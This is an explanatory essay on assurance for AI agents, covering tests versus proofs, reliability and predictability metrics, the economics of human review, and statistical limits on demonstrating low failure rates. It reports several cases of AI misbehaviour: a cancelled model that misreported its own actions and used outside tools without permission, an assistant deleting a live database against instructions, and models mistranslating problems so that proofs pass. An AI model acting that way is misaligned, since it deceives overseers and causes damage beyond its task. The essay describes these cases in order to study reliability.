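# Guarantees and Testing in Advanced AI: What Predictable and Reliable Behaviour Would Require

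## What a test shows and what a guarantee says

In engineering, assurance means finding out whether a system performs as expected. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the evidence comes mainly from tests and guarantees. In a test, somebody runs the system on chosen inputs and records what happens. A guarantee is a claim that follows by valid reasoning from stated assumptions, and it can cover cases that nobody has tested. Builders of aircraft and reactors rely on both. For the large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents, nearly all the evidence comes from testing, and researchers disagree about how far guarantees could replace it.

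A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, one prompt can produce many answers. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) write the output as G(u, r), where u is the prompt and r is the seed that determines the random draws. Each test examines one pair (u, r). The number of possible pairs is enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of only twenty tokens.

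Switching off the random draw does not make the behaviour fully repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, with the randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Identical runs still ended differently, and they attribute the remaining variation to factors such as rounding error and the load on the provider's servers.

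An agent is a language model that acts through tools. When the model writes a request such as "look up this donor", the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. An agent can therefore make mistakes by sending emails or deleting records, as well as by writing wrong sentences. Developers control such systems mostly by training them, testing them, fixing the faults that tests expose and monitoring them in use. This control is empirical, and it does not prove that the systems will behave as intended in untested cases.

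### Capability, reliability, predictability, controllability

A family car shows why these four words need separate meanings. If it can tow a caravan over a mountain pass, it has that capability. If it starts every morning, whatever the weather, it is reliable. The fuel gauge makes it predictable, since the driver can tell before setting out whether the car will run out of fuel. The steering and brakes make it controllable. A car that fails to start one morning in ten is tolerable if those mornings are always freezing, but useless for catching a flight if nobody can tell which mornings it will fail.

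Capability is what an AI system can do at its best, and developers usually report it as a success rate on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently the system does its task across repeated runs and ordinary changes in conditions. To measure consistency across repeated runs, Rabanser and colleagues take the fraction p of runs in which an agent completes a given task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, and four in five score 0.36. Five failures in five also score 1, because the score measures only repeatability.

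Predictability is how well people, or the system itself, can foresee when the system will succeed or fail. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a part of reliability and measure it by asking agents how confident they are. An agent has good calibration if it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence, and good discrimination if it states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 80% for everything, and succeeds at 80% of everything, is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user choose which answers to check.

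Controllability is how far people can limit, correct or stop a system's behaviour with the expected effect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) comes close to this idea by adding recoverability and governability to the usual measures for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

### Four claims from one clean test

Suppose a charity gives an agent access to its donors' names, addresses, bank details and gift amounts. The agent drafts thank-you letters and answers donors' emails. Before launch, the charity runs 10,000 test conversations, including some in which a tester tries to get another person's details, and finds no leaks. The director might now make any of four statements.

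*"We saw no leak"* is a claim about past runs. The evidence for it is the log of the 10,000 runs and some reason to trust the method used to search it. A search for literal names and addresses would miss "the retired dentist on Mill Lane who gave £5,000". Using a second language model as the judge catches more paraphrases but adds that model's own errors, a limitation that Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in their safety scores.

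The claim that an agent passed the suite depends on a standard as well as a record of what the agent did. Someone has to decide in advance which conversations count, what a leak is and how many leaks are acceptable. The pass applies only to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and tools, and is only as good as the suite. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known test of customer-service agents, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

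The claim *"It will not leak in use"* is a forecast, and it needs an argument that real conversations will resemble the tested ones. Engineers call a difference between the inputs in testing and those in use distribution shift. Donors may write in another language, or a fraudster may try something no tester thought of. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone forbidding outputs by their meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. For the charity, that might mean fewer than one leak in 5,000 ordinary conversations, with a separate figure for a determined fraudster. A runtime monitor, a program that watches the system in use and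 intervenes when its behaviour leaves stated limits, can make the forecast safer to rely on.

A guarantee that a system "cannot leak" covers every prompt, every seed and every sequence of actions. Sifakis (2026) explains in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a test can disprove such a guarantee by finding a counterexample, but passing finitely many tests cannot prove that it always holds. The worst behaviour found in an assessment is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, points out.

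Formal verification can support the fourth claim. It means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. The specification must state exactly what behaviour is acceptable, which is hard to do for "leak". For example, it must settle whether merely confirming that somebody is a donor counts as a leak. A proof can be valid even when the specification doesn't capture what was intended. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems and found cases in which a model translated the problem unfaithfully into formal language and then produced a valid proof of the result.

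Amer and colleagues ask people who offer assurances to distinguish between proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectation. The charity's first two statements are measurements, and the fourth needs a proof. The third is an untested expectation until somebody supplies the argument linking the tests to real use. When the stakes are high, that argument takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

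### Kinds of guarantee

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written from within the group behind *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, distinguishes three strengths of proof, and statistics provides a fourth.

A yes-or-no proof settles whether a statement is true, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time. It involves no probabilities.

A sound bound is a computed limit that the true value cannot cross if the assumptions hold. The reply's example is a guarantee of at most a 1% chance that a component's temperature will exceed 15°C, though the real chance may be far lower. Such bounds often come from measuring parts separately and reasoning about how they combine. Suppose the charity puts two filters on outgoing mail and knows that each misses at most one leak in 100. If the filters fail independently, at most one leak in 10,000 gets past both. If they tend to miss the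 same leaks, the figure can be as high as one in 100.

A limit result, or asymptotic guarantee, applies to a calculation that would reach the right answer given unlimited computation. If the calculation is stopped at any point, its estimate may be wrong because it may not yet have reached some region where failures cluster. More computation makes the estimate more trustworthy but doesn't show how large the remaining error is.

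A statistical statement has two numbers, a rate and a confidence level. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The conclusion is only probable because a car whose true rate was exactly one failure per million miles would still complete a million miles without a failure more than a third of the time. The confidence level is how often the sampling method would give a correct bound, so it allows for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, whereas a sound bound includes no such allowance. The car's figure also holds only while conditions on the road stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

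Each kind is a conditional, as the charity's agent shows.

| Kind of guarantee | If this holds | Then this follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no proof | The database software enforces its permissions correctly, and the agent's account has no right to read bank details | The agent never retrieves bank details from the database |
| Sound bound | Each filter misses at most 1 leak in 100, and they fail independently | At most 1 attempted leak in 10,000 gets past both |
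| Limit result | The search would eventually reach every possible conversation, and its model of donors is right | The estimated leak rate approaches the true one as computing time grows |
| Statistical statement | The 10,000 test conversations are independent random draws from real use, and the judge misses nothing | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 conversations in 10,000 leak |

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and its developers have proved that its code behaves as specified. They state the "if" unusually plainly for a working system. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that the start-up code, some 1,200 lines which the proof leaves out, has put the kernel into a proper initial state.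 The page also acknowledges that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". One item bears directly on the donor records. seL4 comes with a proof that secrets do not leak, but the developers state that it covers only the channels visible in their model of the hardware, and they know that others exist. For example, the proof does not cover timing channels, which let an attacker infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem remains valid, but it does not rule out every kind of leak.

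### A scale from 0 to 10

A verifier is any procedure or program that checks whether a system or an output meets a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods, called guaranteed safe AI, in which a verifier uses a world model to check a system against a safety specification. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The researchers rank verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

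| Level | What the verifier does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can audit and compare results |
| 3 | Fills test templates at random to widen coverage, and adds the best automated evaluations |
| 4 | Generates new test inputs in response to the system's earlier outputs, trying to fool it (black-box fuzzing) |
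| 5 | Does the same while also using the system's internal states to steer the search (white-box fuzzing) |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6, searching the most suspicious areas first |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much of the space of possibilities it has covered after a finite time |
| 9 | Computes a sound bound on the probability of failure, including the case of a proof that it is zero |
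| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8 to 10 give what the paper regards as strong guarantees, because they produce a statement about the cases nobody examined after a finite amount of computing. A charity that stops a level 5 search on Friday evening has a list of leaks, possibly an empty one, and no figure for what the search missed. At level 7 it also knows that the search would have found everything eventually, but that is little help once the search has stopped. Level 10 adds less than it seems to. The paper remarks that level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no human could follow.

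The paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser than this cut-off. It accepts an asymptotic guarantee, which belongs at level 6 or 7 on the scale, so "guaranteed safe" covers more than "strongly guaranteed". The statistical statement has no obvious level on the scale. It yields a number after finite work, as level 8 does, but an unlucky sample can make the number wrong, which a sound bound rules out.

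There is good reason to put testing and proof on one scale, as the ranking does, because a test of every possible case is a proof. Someone who tries all four settings of a lamp with two switches has verified its current wiring. Moving from level 1 to level 8 mostly means running more cases, choosing them better and finally knowing how many remain. For a language model with 10^100 possible short prompts, almost all will always remain untested, so the higher levels depend on reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once. Nobody can yet do that for the behaviour that matters most in the largest models. *Singapore Consensus 2026* concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances of this type about frontier systems, the most capable models of the day.

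The scale also leaves out the quality of a claim's assumptions, since it grades only the claim's form. The charity could learn less from a level 9 bound derived from a poor model of donor behaviour than from a level 2 test on last year's real emails.

### A guarantee with a number other than zero

A proof that the chance of a leak is at most one in a million is a guarantee, even though it allows for leaks. Critics often take "guarantee" to mean a promise that nothing will go wrong. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that advocates believe they can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex systems in the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which quotes Dickson's paper, answers that this is a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates, and it is right about the definitions.

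Older branches of engineering work with failure rates above zero. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Dickson says he would find the claims much more reasonable if they concerned only very rough estimates of failure rates, so the two sides are closer on zero risk than the exchange suggests. They still disagree about whether anyone can check the assumptions behind a figure like one in a million when the system deals with people, who are much harder to model than a bridge.

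## Why capability is worth less without control

An agent's worth depends on its success rate, but also on what its failures cost and whether anyone foresees them or catches them in time. A small calculation with invented prices shows how much this can matter.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the charity's agent answers donors' emails. A correct answer saves £10 of staff time. A wrong answer that nobody notices costs £1,000 on average, in refunds, apologies and lost donations. Having a member of staff review an answer before it goes out costs £4. Assume for now that the review catches every wrong answer and that a caught one costs nothing beyond the review. If a share p of the agent's answers are correct, an unreviewed answer is worth 10p − 1,000(1 − p) pounds on average, and a reviewed answer is worth 10p − 4 pounds.

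| Success rate | Value per task, unattended | Value per task, reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −£495.00 | £1.00 |
| 90% | −£91.00 | £5.00 |
| 99% | −£0.10 | £5.90 |
| 99.6% | £5.96 | £5.96 |
| 99.9% | £8.99 | £5.99 |

Unattended use makes money only above a success rate of 1,000/1,010, or about 99.01%, while reviewed use makes money above 40%. Between 99.01% and 99.6%, the charity could make money by leaving the agent unattended, but it would make more by reviewing its work. An improvement from 50% to 90% would look impressive on any test of capability, but it would be worth nothing for unattended use, because the charity still wouldn't run the agent without review.

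The success rate an agent needs to be worth using depends only on how the cost of a failure compares with the value of a success. If a success earns £10 and a failure costs £10, the agent must succeed more than 50% of the time. If a failure costs £100,000 instead, it must succeed more than 99.99% of the time.

Review is a simple form of control because it lets people correct the agent before its answer takes effect. But the review has to be good. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the £5 profit becomes a loss when the reviewer misses more than one in twenty failures.

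Predictability is also worth money. Suppose the 90% agent fails only on emails about legacies in wills, which make up a tenth of the post. The charity can send those to its staff and leave the agent to handle the rest alone. The agent's success rate across all emails is still 90%, but because the charity knows which emails the agent fails on, it earns £9 per email on average without any reviewing.

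### Errors over many steps

Agents often take long chains of actions, and small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 100-step task to exceed the charity's threshold of 99.01%, each step can fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them, and neither assumption is safe. Without independence, a 99% success rate at every step is compatible with almost any success rate for the whole task. If the errors all fall in the same few runs, perhaps because the database was down, 99% of runs are free of errors, but if every run contains exactly one error, at a different step each time, no run is free of errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together,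 and therefore warns against multiplying the reliabilities of components. Shared failures raise the success rate of a chain of steps because they leave more runs free of errors, but they do harm when one agent's job is to check another.

Agents are much more reliable on long tasks if they can correct their own errors. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and then notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, or about 90% over 100 steps. Programming agents can do this when a failing test points to the mistake. But an agent that has emailed the wrong donor can't take the email back, and one that misread its instructions at the start may not notice anything wrong later.

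In practice, agents do seem to succeed less often on longer tasks. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) discusses measurements of agents on software and cybersecurity tasks, where the chance of success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve as the time a human expert would need increases. The paper explains the curve by a chance of failure at each step, assuming that the steps depend on one another to a similar degree. So errors do compound on average, but the 37% figure is an illustration, not a forecast for any particular agent.

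### How reliability has changed as models improved

Rabanser and colleagues examined whether reliability has kept up with capability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Tau-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers kept 26 of its airline tasks, which involve bookings, refunds and cancellations.

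The researchers ran each task five times and also rewrote its instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They made tools fail, changed the format of data and asked each agent afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then searched the records for broken rules. The researchers used the results to compute twelve metrics in four dimensions.

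| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | Low, with little improvement |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action | Higher than for order |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | Lower than for mix |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay steady | Very variable, above all on GAIA |
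| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy that survives tool failures | Near the maximum for most models |
| | Environment | Share that survives changes of format | Near the maximum for most models |
| | Wording | Share that survives rewritten instructions | Varies widely between models |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | Clearly better in newer models |
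| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | Better on tau-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and outcome, which combines the two above | Better on tau-bench |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Clearly better in newer models |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen | Mostly low to moderate |

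The researchers' overall score averages the first three dimensions. They report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic actions by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily but the overall score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on Tau-bench and barely any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs.

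Outcome consistency should be reported separately from accuracy. Suppose two agents each have 80% accuracy, so a leaderboard that runs each task once would not distinguish them. The first solves every task in four runs out of five, so its probability of success, p, is 0.8 on each task and its consistency score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The second always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, so p is either 1 or 0 on each task and its score is 1.

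Once the charity has learned which tasks the second agent solves, it can give the agent only those tasks, leave it unattended, and earn £8 per task on average. The first agent loses £192 per task when left unattended, and no subset of the tasks is safe to give it. However, it will solve almost any task at least once in five attempts, so it may be the better choice where a machine can check the outputs and pick out a correct one.

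The formula can penalise progress because repeated failure also scores 1. When a better model succeeds in three runs out of five on a task that its predecessor always failed, the score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although the model has become more useful. Some of the missing progress in consistency may therefore come from tasks that models have begun to solve but do not yet solve reliably. Rabanser and colleagues also observed that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they kept failing them.

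The good scores for tool failures also come from a mild test. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but in their published procedure the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time. At those rates, the agent would see a failure in only about 2% of calls.

Discrimination is the result that matters most for cutting the cost of review. Suppose the charity's staff review only the fifth of answers in which a 90% agent has least confidence. This cuts the cost of review from £4 to £0.80 per task, but it is worthwhile only if that fifth contains about 97% of the failures. If the confidence scores carry no information, the charity loses £71.80 per task. On tau-bench, setting aside the least confident answers of most models improved accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.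 Nearly all the agents were also still badly overconfident on tau-bench, so the progress in calibration began from a poor starting point.

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample, and they gave the agents only one set of surrounding software for each benchmark. The newest model in the study is from May 2026, so the results don't cover the next generation. The study still establishes that accuracy can improve substantially without consistency improving with it.

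### The case for putting predictability first

Zhou and colleagues conclude from this sort of gap that developers should prioritise predictability over performance. They distinguish provably valid systems, which are right for every input, from probably valid systems, which are right on average. They consider provable validity infeasible for a general-purpose model, partly because no single specification covers everything people use it for. Probable validity isn't enough, because users can't tell from an average whether to trust the next answer. They propose predictably valid systems instead, which may fail often as long as people can predict where.

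One illustration compares six self-driving cars, each of which completes 62.5% of its journeys properly. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy it is, and those of two more cars on both. The failures of the last two follow no simple pattern. A passenger with a map can use car A safely by staying off mountain roads, but has no comparable way to avoid the last car's failures.

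Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster from a chosen group can achieve:

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast of whether the outcome V will be good, given the task i, the system s and the user u. S is a penalty for the distance between that forecast and the actual outcome v, and the minimum is taken over all the forecasters that somebody has the resources to build. Unpredictability is therefore relative to the forecaster. The same car may be unpredictable to its passenger and quite predictable to an engineer with weather data. The forecaster also doesn't have to predict every detail, since a passenger needs to know whether the car will arrive safely and not each turn of the wheel.

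The argument for putting predictability first is that other goals depend on it. A driver who must take over in difficult conditions has to know that those conditions are coming. Courts that assign liability ask whether somebody could have foreseen the harm. A rule such as "don't use the system when the risk exceeds 1%" can't be applied without an estimate of the risk.

Who should forecast an AI system's successes is partly an empirical question, and people do it poorly. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, described by Zhou and colleagues, participants' predictions had an average squared error of about 0.25, the same as answering "50%" every time. They judged the system as they would a person, losing their trust in it after one mistake on an easy question and trusting it too much after one success on a hard question.

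Separate forecasting programs, called assessors, do better. One assessor rated each question on 18 scales of difficulty and used the ratings to predict whether 15 language models would answer it correctly. Given one question that a model would get right and one that it would get wrong, the assessor identified which was which about 84% of the time, and 81% on unfamiliar kinds of task. In an older experiment with GPT-3 models, refusing every task with a predicted success rate below 1% avoided 46% of failures and lost only 1.5% of correct answers. This raised accuracy from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on those that remained. That is a useful gain for little effort, but 69.2% is still far below the 99.01% that the charity needs. The gain also depends on predictions from past results, so it isn't guaranteed on tasks unlike those in the data.

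Zhou and colleagues concede that "predictability first", taken literally, has an absurd consequence, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. They propose weighing predictability against capability. They suggest that a weaker but more predictable entrant might be preferable to a stronger one in one competition between navigation agents.

Whether that would be right depends on how much a failure costs the charity. If each failure costs £1,000, knowing where a 90% agent fails raises its unattended value from −£91 to £9. If each costs £1, the same knowledge raises it only from £8.90 to £9, and the charity would do better to buy a more accurate agent. Predictability deserves priority where an unnoticed failure costs far more than a success earns, but not for brainstorming or first drafts.

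### A capable model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

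Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

Both faults affect the break-even calculation. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own account will miss the failures it leaves out, and missing one failure in twenty is enough to wipe out the profit on a 90% agent. An agent that acts beyond its task can also do damage beyond it, which raises the cost of each failure. The more a user wants to leave the model alone with long jobs, which were its main selling point, the more both faults matter.

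OpenAI had also held back part of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company slowed the launch for extra safety testing and restricted Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI says in its safety overview that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as people intend, before staff could use it internally.

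The cancelled release is limited evidence because it is a single decision and the account of the tests comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also expected its next models to be even more capable, which made this one easier to give up. It didn't need a formal guarantee to act either, since a failed test is reason enough to stop a release.

### Objections, and the uses they cover

One objection is that people work without guarantees. Employers hire accountants without formal proof that they will be reliable, and human volunteers typically answer a little over 90% of GAIA questions correctly, well below the charity's threshold. The objection is sound against anyone who demands proof before any use, but the calculation requires only a low enough rate of costly failures. Organisations get that from people by adding second signatures, spending limits and audits.

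An agent can take over a person's job on the same terms if those checks work equally well on the agent, but they may not. Experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that a manager's sense of when a colleague is out of their depth is misleading when applied to a model. A model may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of conversations, whereas a thousand clerks would make different mistakes. Legal responsibility is easier to maintain. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. This objection therefore applies to routine work where losses are limited and checks already exist, such as processing small expense claims.

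A second objection is that AI is already valuable when a person reviews its output. The clearest case is programming, where assistants have spread widely although they are not fully reliable. Rabanser and colleagues attribute their spread to the person who reviews and approves the output before it takes effect.

The calculation supports this objection, since reviewed use is worthwhile from a 40% success rate. Rabanser and colleagues also say that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The objection therefore applies to drafts, code, research and anything else that a competent person can inspect before it takes effect, but not to live conversations with customers or actions too fast or too numerous to inspect. Calling a tool an assistant doesn't mean that anyone reviews its actions. Replit's programming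 assistant, an example Rabanser and colleagues mention, deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and nobody had a chance to review the deletion.

Review also becomes harder to sustain as agents improve. If a task takes the agent a minute and the reviewer an hour, the reviewer's time limits how much work the agent can do. Reviewers then face growing pressure to stop checking, perhaps long before the failure rate is low enough to justify it.

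The most serious objection is that reliability may improve with capability. An agent with 100% accuracy is necessarily consistent and predictable. Some evidence also supports the objection. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules, and models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. For a fixed task with stable conditions, such as sorting invoices of a familiar kind, it is reasonable to expect better models to cross the threshold eventually. The 99.9% agent in the table earns £3 more per task unattended than reviewed, so reviewing its work would waste money.

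Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy, and that benchmark designers keep producing harder tasks. Users likewise give better agents longer and more consequential jobs, where failures do more harm and the required success rate is therefore higher. The link between capability and reliability is also not automatic, since GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest about its actions. The objection applies to tasks that stay the same while models improve, and is weakest for the new tasks that people most want to delegate.

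Even for a stable task, the charity has to know whether its agent succeeds 99.9% or 98.9% of the time. In a test on a hundred emails, the most likely result is no failures at the higher rate and one at the lower, a difference that could easily be luck. In unattended use, the charity earns an average of £8.99 per task at the higher rate and loses £1.11 at the lower.

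## How much testing can establish

A short calculation shows how many emails a test needs to establish a given success rate. It assumes that the test emails are drawn independently and at random from the emails donors will send, and that whoever marks the answers makes no mistakes. Real use often differs from the test, which makes the results too optimistic, but testing is severely limited even when both assumptions hold.

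### The bound after a clean test

Let p be the unknown chance that the agent fails on a random email. The chance that it gets through n emails without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a large p. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

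The charity profits from unattended use if the agent fails on fewer than 0.99% of emails, and about 300 tests without a failure are enough to show that. But even a good agent, one that fails on only 0.1% of emails, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. To show that unattended use beats reviewed use, which requires a failure rate below 0.4%, the charity needs about 750 tests without a failure, and the same agent would probably fail at least one of them. The charity can allow for a few failures by planning a longer test in advance. One failure in n tests gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 4.7/n, and two failures give about 6.3/n.

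Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p takes about 3/p independent tests with no failures. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, which means only about 50% more tests, but each tenfold reduction in p takes ten times as many.

| Clean tests | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
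| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column gives upper bounds, not predictions. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate may well be zero, but those tests alone can't show that it is.

### A billion hours without a failure

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of test cases. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. Demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours with 95% confidence therefore takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need about 342 years.

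The target is less extreme than it looks because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Each aircraft also carries many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that a single copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Their target is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours, and 95% confidence requires a failure-free run three times as long as the average wait for a failure. Dividing 1.14 million years by ten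 and multiplying by three gives the 342,000 years.

Butler and Finelli then examined two ways round the problem. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the bugs that cause failures most often show up first, and the rest are harder to find and less worth finding. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

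The second way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Inputs that are difficult for one team tend to be difficult for the others.

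Testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of three in 100 million hours, which is over 300 times too low. The charity would face the same problem with its two mail filters.

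Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough to meet their target. They set this case aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second. The exception matters more for language models, because a provider can run thousands of test conversations at once. At an invented price of a penny each, three billion conversations would cost £30 million, which a large developer could afford.

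Somebody would still have to mark the test conversations. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the marking more important. If a language model judges the answers and misses half the failures, a run of n conversations with no detected failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it also wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, three billion conversations produce 300,000 false alarms, and people have to check each one before they can call the run clean.

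### What prior knowledge can add

Operating records show that telephone exchanges and other complicated systems have achieved very high reliability. The 1993 papers argue only that no one can demonstrate this reliability before a system has been in use for years. Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked how much an engineer's other knowledge could add to the evidence from testing. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it using the test results.

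Take an engineer who begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who gives the program an even chance of lasting a million hours after the same test must have put the chance at 46% before the test began. The test raised it by four percentage points, so almost all the engineer's confidence comes from the prior belief.

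That belief needs its own evidence. One source is the development method's track record. If n past projects all met their target, and the engineer had no opinion beforehand, the next one has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of doing so. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of missing the target. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which is a weak assumption for AI systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises retesting the affected parts whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

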